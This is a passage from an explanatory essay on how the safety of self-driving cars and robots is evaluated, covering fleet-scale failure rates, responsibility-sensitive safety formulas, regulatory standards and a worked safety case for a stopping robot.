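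A counterexample is more useful here, because it shows engineers what an attacker could do. But the search has to cover the disturbances an attacker could physically cause. Sinha and colleagues describe falsification as a search among situations that P₀ includes, and research on adversarial examples as a search among small changes to items in a dataset. An attacker isn't bound by either limit, so the evaluator would do better to list the possible attacks, such as putting up a poster or shining a light at the camera, and then search that set or try to prove safety over it.

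### A small probability and a large fleet

Even a very low failure probability can mean many failures across a large fleet. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* cites International Energy Agency figures of 8,000 robotaxis in China and the United States in 2025 and a forecast of between 700,000 and three million worldwide by 2035. If each made 20 trips a day and one trip in a million ended in a serious failure, the 2025 fleet would have about one serious failure every six days, and the 2035 fleet would have between 14 and 60 a day.

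- With 8,000 cars, there are 160,000 trips a day and about 58 failures a year.
- With three million cars, there are 60 million trips a day and about 60 failures a day, or nearly 22,000 a year.

To keep the total at 58 a year, the larger fleet would have to fail no more than once in 375 million trips. By the rule of three, demonstrating this rate takes about 1.1 billion trips without a failure, and the fleet of 8,000 would need 19 years to make them.

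This is an objection to approving a robot just because p looks small, more than to estimation itself, since nobody can calculate these totals without p. Even 22,000 failures a year could be an improvement if human drivers would have caused more on the same trips. The failures may also happen together, because every car in a fleet can run the same software. A new kind of road sign could confuse all of them on the same day.

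### A good average with a group at high risk

Suppose a car passes somebody in a wheelchair on one trip in 100, and its failure probability is one in 10,000 on those trips and zero on all others. Its average failure probability is then one in a million. If human drivers fail on three trips in a million, whoever they pass, the car is three times as safe as a human driver on average but about 33 times as dangerous for wheelchair users.

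*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that aggregate figures can obscure rare failures. Waymo's average also hides differences between cities. Its crash record looked much better in Phoenix than in Austin, though it had driven few miles in Austin.

Evaluators can estimate the failure rate for each group, but this takes many more trials. Three million trips without a failure put the average rate below one in a million. Only 30,000 of those trips would involve a wheelchair user, which puts the rate for that group below one in 10,000. Evaluators also have to think of a group before they can estimate its rate. A falsification search that varies the appearance of pedestrians might suggest one.

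### Repairing a failure that happened once

In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars and estimated in the recall notice that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

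Engineers had reason to fix the software despite the low failure rate, because they could see what had gone wrong and correct it with an update. The same applies to a failure found in simulation, once someone confirms it is real. Frequency matters more when engineers can't repair everything, or when a repair might make something else worse.

### Proving that a car does not cause collisions

No one can prove that a car in traffic will never be in a collision, because another driver can always hit it, but it may be possible to prove that the car never causes one. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed this approach in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They wanted a fatality rate of one per billion hours, a thousandth of their figure for human drivers, and calculated that demonstrating it on the road would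 take about 30 billion miles of driving.

Their alternative, responsibility-sensitive safety, turns common-sense driving rules into formulas. The best known says how far a car must stay behind the one in front:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B).

Here v is the speed of the rear car and w is the speed of the front car. The rear car takes time ρ to respond, may accelerate at up to a in the meantime, and then brakes at b or harder. The front car never brakes harder than B. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. If d is negative, the required distance is zero.

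For two cars at 20 m/s, with ρ = 1 second, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s², the required distance is 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres. A car that starts at a safe distance and brakes as soon as the distance stops being safe can't run into the car ahead, whatever that car does within the stated limits. Similar rules cover changing lanes, giving way and driving past places where a pedestrian may be hidden. If everyone followed the rules, there would be no collisions. A car that follows them may still crash if others don't, but under the rules someone else is then at fault.

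Critics have focused on the proof's constants. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, point out that braking depends on the road surface, the slope and the condition of the vehicles. If worn tyres reduce the rear car's braking to 3 m/s², it needs a gap of 76.7 metres, about 20 more than the proof's safe distance of 56.5 metres. Pessimistic constants avoid this problem but leave gaps that other drivers will move into. Even 56.5 metres is a gap of 2.8 seconds, while drivers are usually advised to leave two.

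The proof also assumes that the car knows where everyone is. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing errors statistically, by validating several sensing systems separately and relying on their errors being nearly independent. The method therefore still needs estimation, but only for the sensors. That seems a real gain, because the rules for keeping a distance don't have to be tested again each time the network that processes camera images changes. But passengers also care about crashes that are somebody else's fault, and only a measured rate covers those.

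### What regulators and standards ask for

None of the main approval rules and standards requires a proof about a robot's whole closed loop. Most combine several kinds of evidence.

| Rules | Main evidence required |
|---|---|
| Aviation rules for large aeroplanes | calculated failure rates, and no catastrophe from a single failure |
| European guidance on machine learning in aircraft | documented development and measured performance; proofs are one option |
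| UN rules on automated driving | a reasoned argument, supported by tests and monitoring |
| UL 4600 | a reasoned argument, with independent assessment |
| ISO standards for road vehicles | a reasoned argument, calculated hardware failure rates, and a search for hazardous situations |
| ISO 10218:2025 for industrial robots | a risk assessment, calculated failure rates for safety functions, and measured contact forces |

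**Aviation.** Under European and US guidance for large aeroplanes, a catastrophic failure condition should have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour or less. Showing this by flying would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. Manufacturers therefore calculate the probability from the failure rates of the parts. The rules also require that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophe, so approval depends on whether such a failure exists as well as on how often catastrophic failure conditions are expected to occur.

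This calculation suits parts that wear out. Software doesn't wear out, so aviation standards instead require more rigorous development and testing where an error would do more harm. Engineers are expected to trace each piece of code to a written requirement, which doesn't work for the weights of a neural network. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been developing an approach called learning assurance. Under its 2024 concept paper, developers should define the operating conditions, show that the data cover them, measure performance on separate data, and check that small changes in the input don't cause large changes in the output. Formal methods can provide some of this evidence. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on more detailed specifications.

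The runway detector that Moss and colleagues studied fails far more often than once in a billion times, so an aircraft using it would need other systems to catch its errors.

In June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for self-driving vehicles, in two versions. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), one version binds the countries that apply it, including Japan and those of the European Union, and these countries recognise each other's approvals. The other is a template for countries such as the United States and China. A country that decides it can't adopt the template has to explain why, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety regulator, NHTSA.

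According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the rules were expected to take effect in about a month, but an official of the responsible working party told AFP, in a report carried by The Korea Herald, that they would take effect in January 2027. The later date is more likely for the binding version, because such regulations normally take effect at least six months after countries receive notice.

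Manufacturers must submit a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. Inside Global Tech notes that the rules don't prescribe fixed tests. Manufacturers must use simulation, track tests and road tests to show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. UN News reports that they must also show that their simulators are credible, undergo audits of how they manage safety, and monitor the vehicles in use.

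Comparing an automated car with a careful driver does not settle whether approval should depend on the existence of failures or their frequency. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance that lets manufacturers define that driver as they choose, provided they explain their choice, with no approach presumed better than the others. One company could compare its cars' crash rate with that of a group of drivers, while another could show that its cars follow rules of behaviour. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) still described the guidance as a draft, with a revision due in September. The International Automobile Federation's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* calls the UN rules a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology.

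The European Union already had its own rules for fully automated vehicles. In addition to performance requirements and tests, the European Commission's 2022 regulation requires manufacturers to document that the system is free of unreasonable risk. It also gives one death in ten million hours of operation as an indicative criterion, but manufacturers may justify a different measure.

UL 4600, a voluntary US standard first published in 2020, covers products that operate without human supervision. It requires a safety case and an independent assessment of that case. It lists many hazards and mistakes that the safety case must address, but doesn't set a minimum performance level or dictate which tests to run.

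The ISO standards divide the problem by cause. ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a broken sensor, and sets a target for the most critical functions of less than one dangerous hardware failure in 100 million hours. ISO 21448 deals with harm that occurs although nothing is broken, for instance when low sun blinds a camera. It requires engineers to look for hazardous situations they don't yet know about, a search well suited to falsification, and to show that the remaining risk meets a criterion they have justified. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds requirements for AI components, including their training data, and requires an argument that the component is safe enough for its role.

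Safety arguments have had to cover more as cars have become more automated. According to *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), from the car industry working group MISRA, the group's first guidelines covered only the safety case that ISO 26262 requires. The 2024 document covers the prevention of harm to people in general.

ISO 10218:2025, the safety standard for industrial robots, starts from a risk assessment of the robot and its workplace. It then relies heavily on separate safety functions, such as an emergency stop or a limit on speed near people. Many of these must have a dangerous failure rate below one per million hours, which manufacturers calculate from component data. Where people and robots may touch, integrators measure the force and pressure of contact and compare them with limits for each part of the body.

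This arrangement allows a learned policy because the safety functions can overrule it, as the filter described earlier does. It is harder to apply if the robot slows down only when a neural network recognises a person. The network is then part of a safety function, and a calculation based on hardware failures doesn't include cases where the network fails to recognise someone.

### A safety case for the stopping robot

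A safety case consists of a main claim, smaller claims that together imply it, and evidence for each. Suppose a company wants approval for the robot that stops in front of a wall. Its engineers have now set it to start braking at an estimated distance of 1.5 metres instead of 1.3. The main claim is that the robot hits the wall in at most about one in 10,000 runs.

| Claim | Evidence | What remains open |
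|---|---|---|
| The robot stops in time if its distance estimate is at most 0.45 m too long and it brakes at 1.91 m/s² or harder | a proof | whether both conditions hold |
| The estimate is more than 0.45 m too long on fewer than one run in 10,000 | 30,000 random runs without a larger error | conditions that the runs did not sample |
| The known causes of large errors no longer lead to collisions | a search for failures, followed by repairs and repeat tests | causes that the search did not find |
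| The robot brakes at 1.91 m/s² or harder | a brake test every morning | wear or a wet floor later in the day |

A collision requires either a larger error or weaker brakes, so its probability is at most the sum of their probabilities. The second claim puts the probability of a larger error below one in 10,000, at 95% confidence.

The company could have skipped the proof and counted collisions in the same 30,000 runs, which would have given the same bound directly if there were none. Separating the claims saves work when something changes. If the engineers retrain the network, they have to repeat the 30,000 runs but not the proof. If they fit a heavier battery, they have to check the brakes again, but the measurements of the camera error should still be valid. The search can find specific failures that the random runs might miss. For example, it might find that a glass door at a certain time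 of day makes the estimate 0.8 metres too long, which a matte strip on the glass may fix.

The separate claims also have to fit together. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that components verified individually can still form an unsafe system if their assumptions don't match. Here the proof concerns the error when the robot should start to brake. If the people who ran the 30,000 trials recorded the average error over each approach, an average of 0.2 metres could include an error of 0.6 metres at the end, and the trial results could not be combined with the proof.

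Even if every claim in the table is true, the case leaves some things unsupported. It is about a wall, so it provides no evidence about a person who steps in front of the robot. It assumes that nobody interferes with the camera and that the building stays as it was during the trials. It also doesn't establish that one collision in 10,000 runs is acceptable. At 200 runs a day, that rate allows about seven collisions a year, which may be acceptable for a robot with a rubber bumper but not for one that carries acid.

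Zheng and colleagues want safety arguments of this kind to continue after approval, with failures and broken assumptions found during the robot's use helping to revise the tests and proofs. If the stopping robot failed a morning brake test, for example, the fourth claim would need to be re-examined.

A safety case can also be persuasive but wrong, since the people who write it usually want the system approved. In 2006, a fire on a Royal Air Force Nimrod killed all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, and Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) concluded that a competent one would have revealed the danger. He found that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe. An independent reviewer of the stopping robot should therefore try to disprove the argument, for example by running a different kind of search or by choosing the test conditions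 without the company's help.
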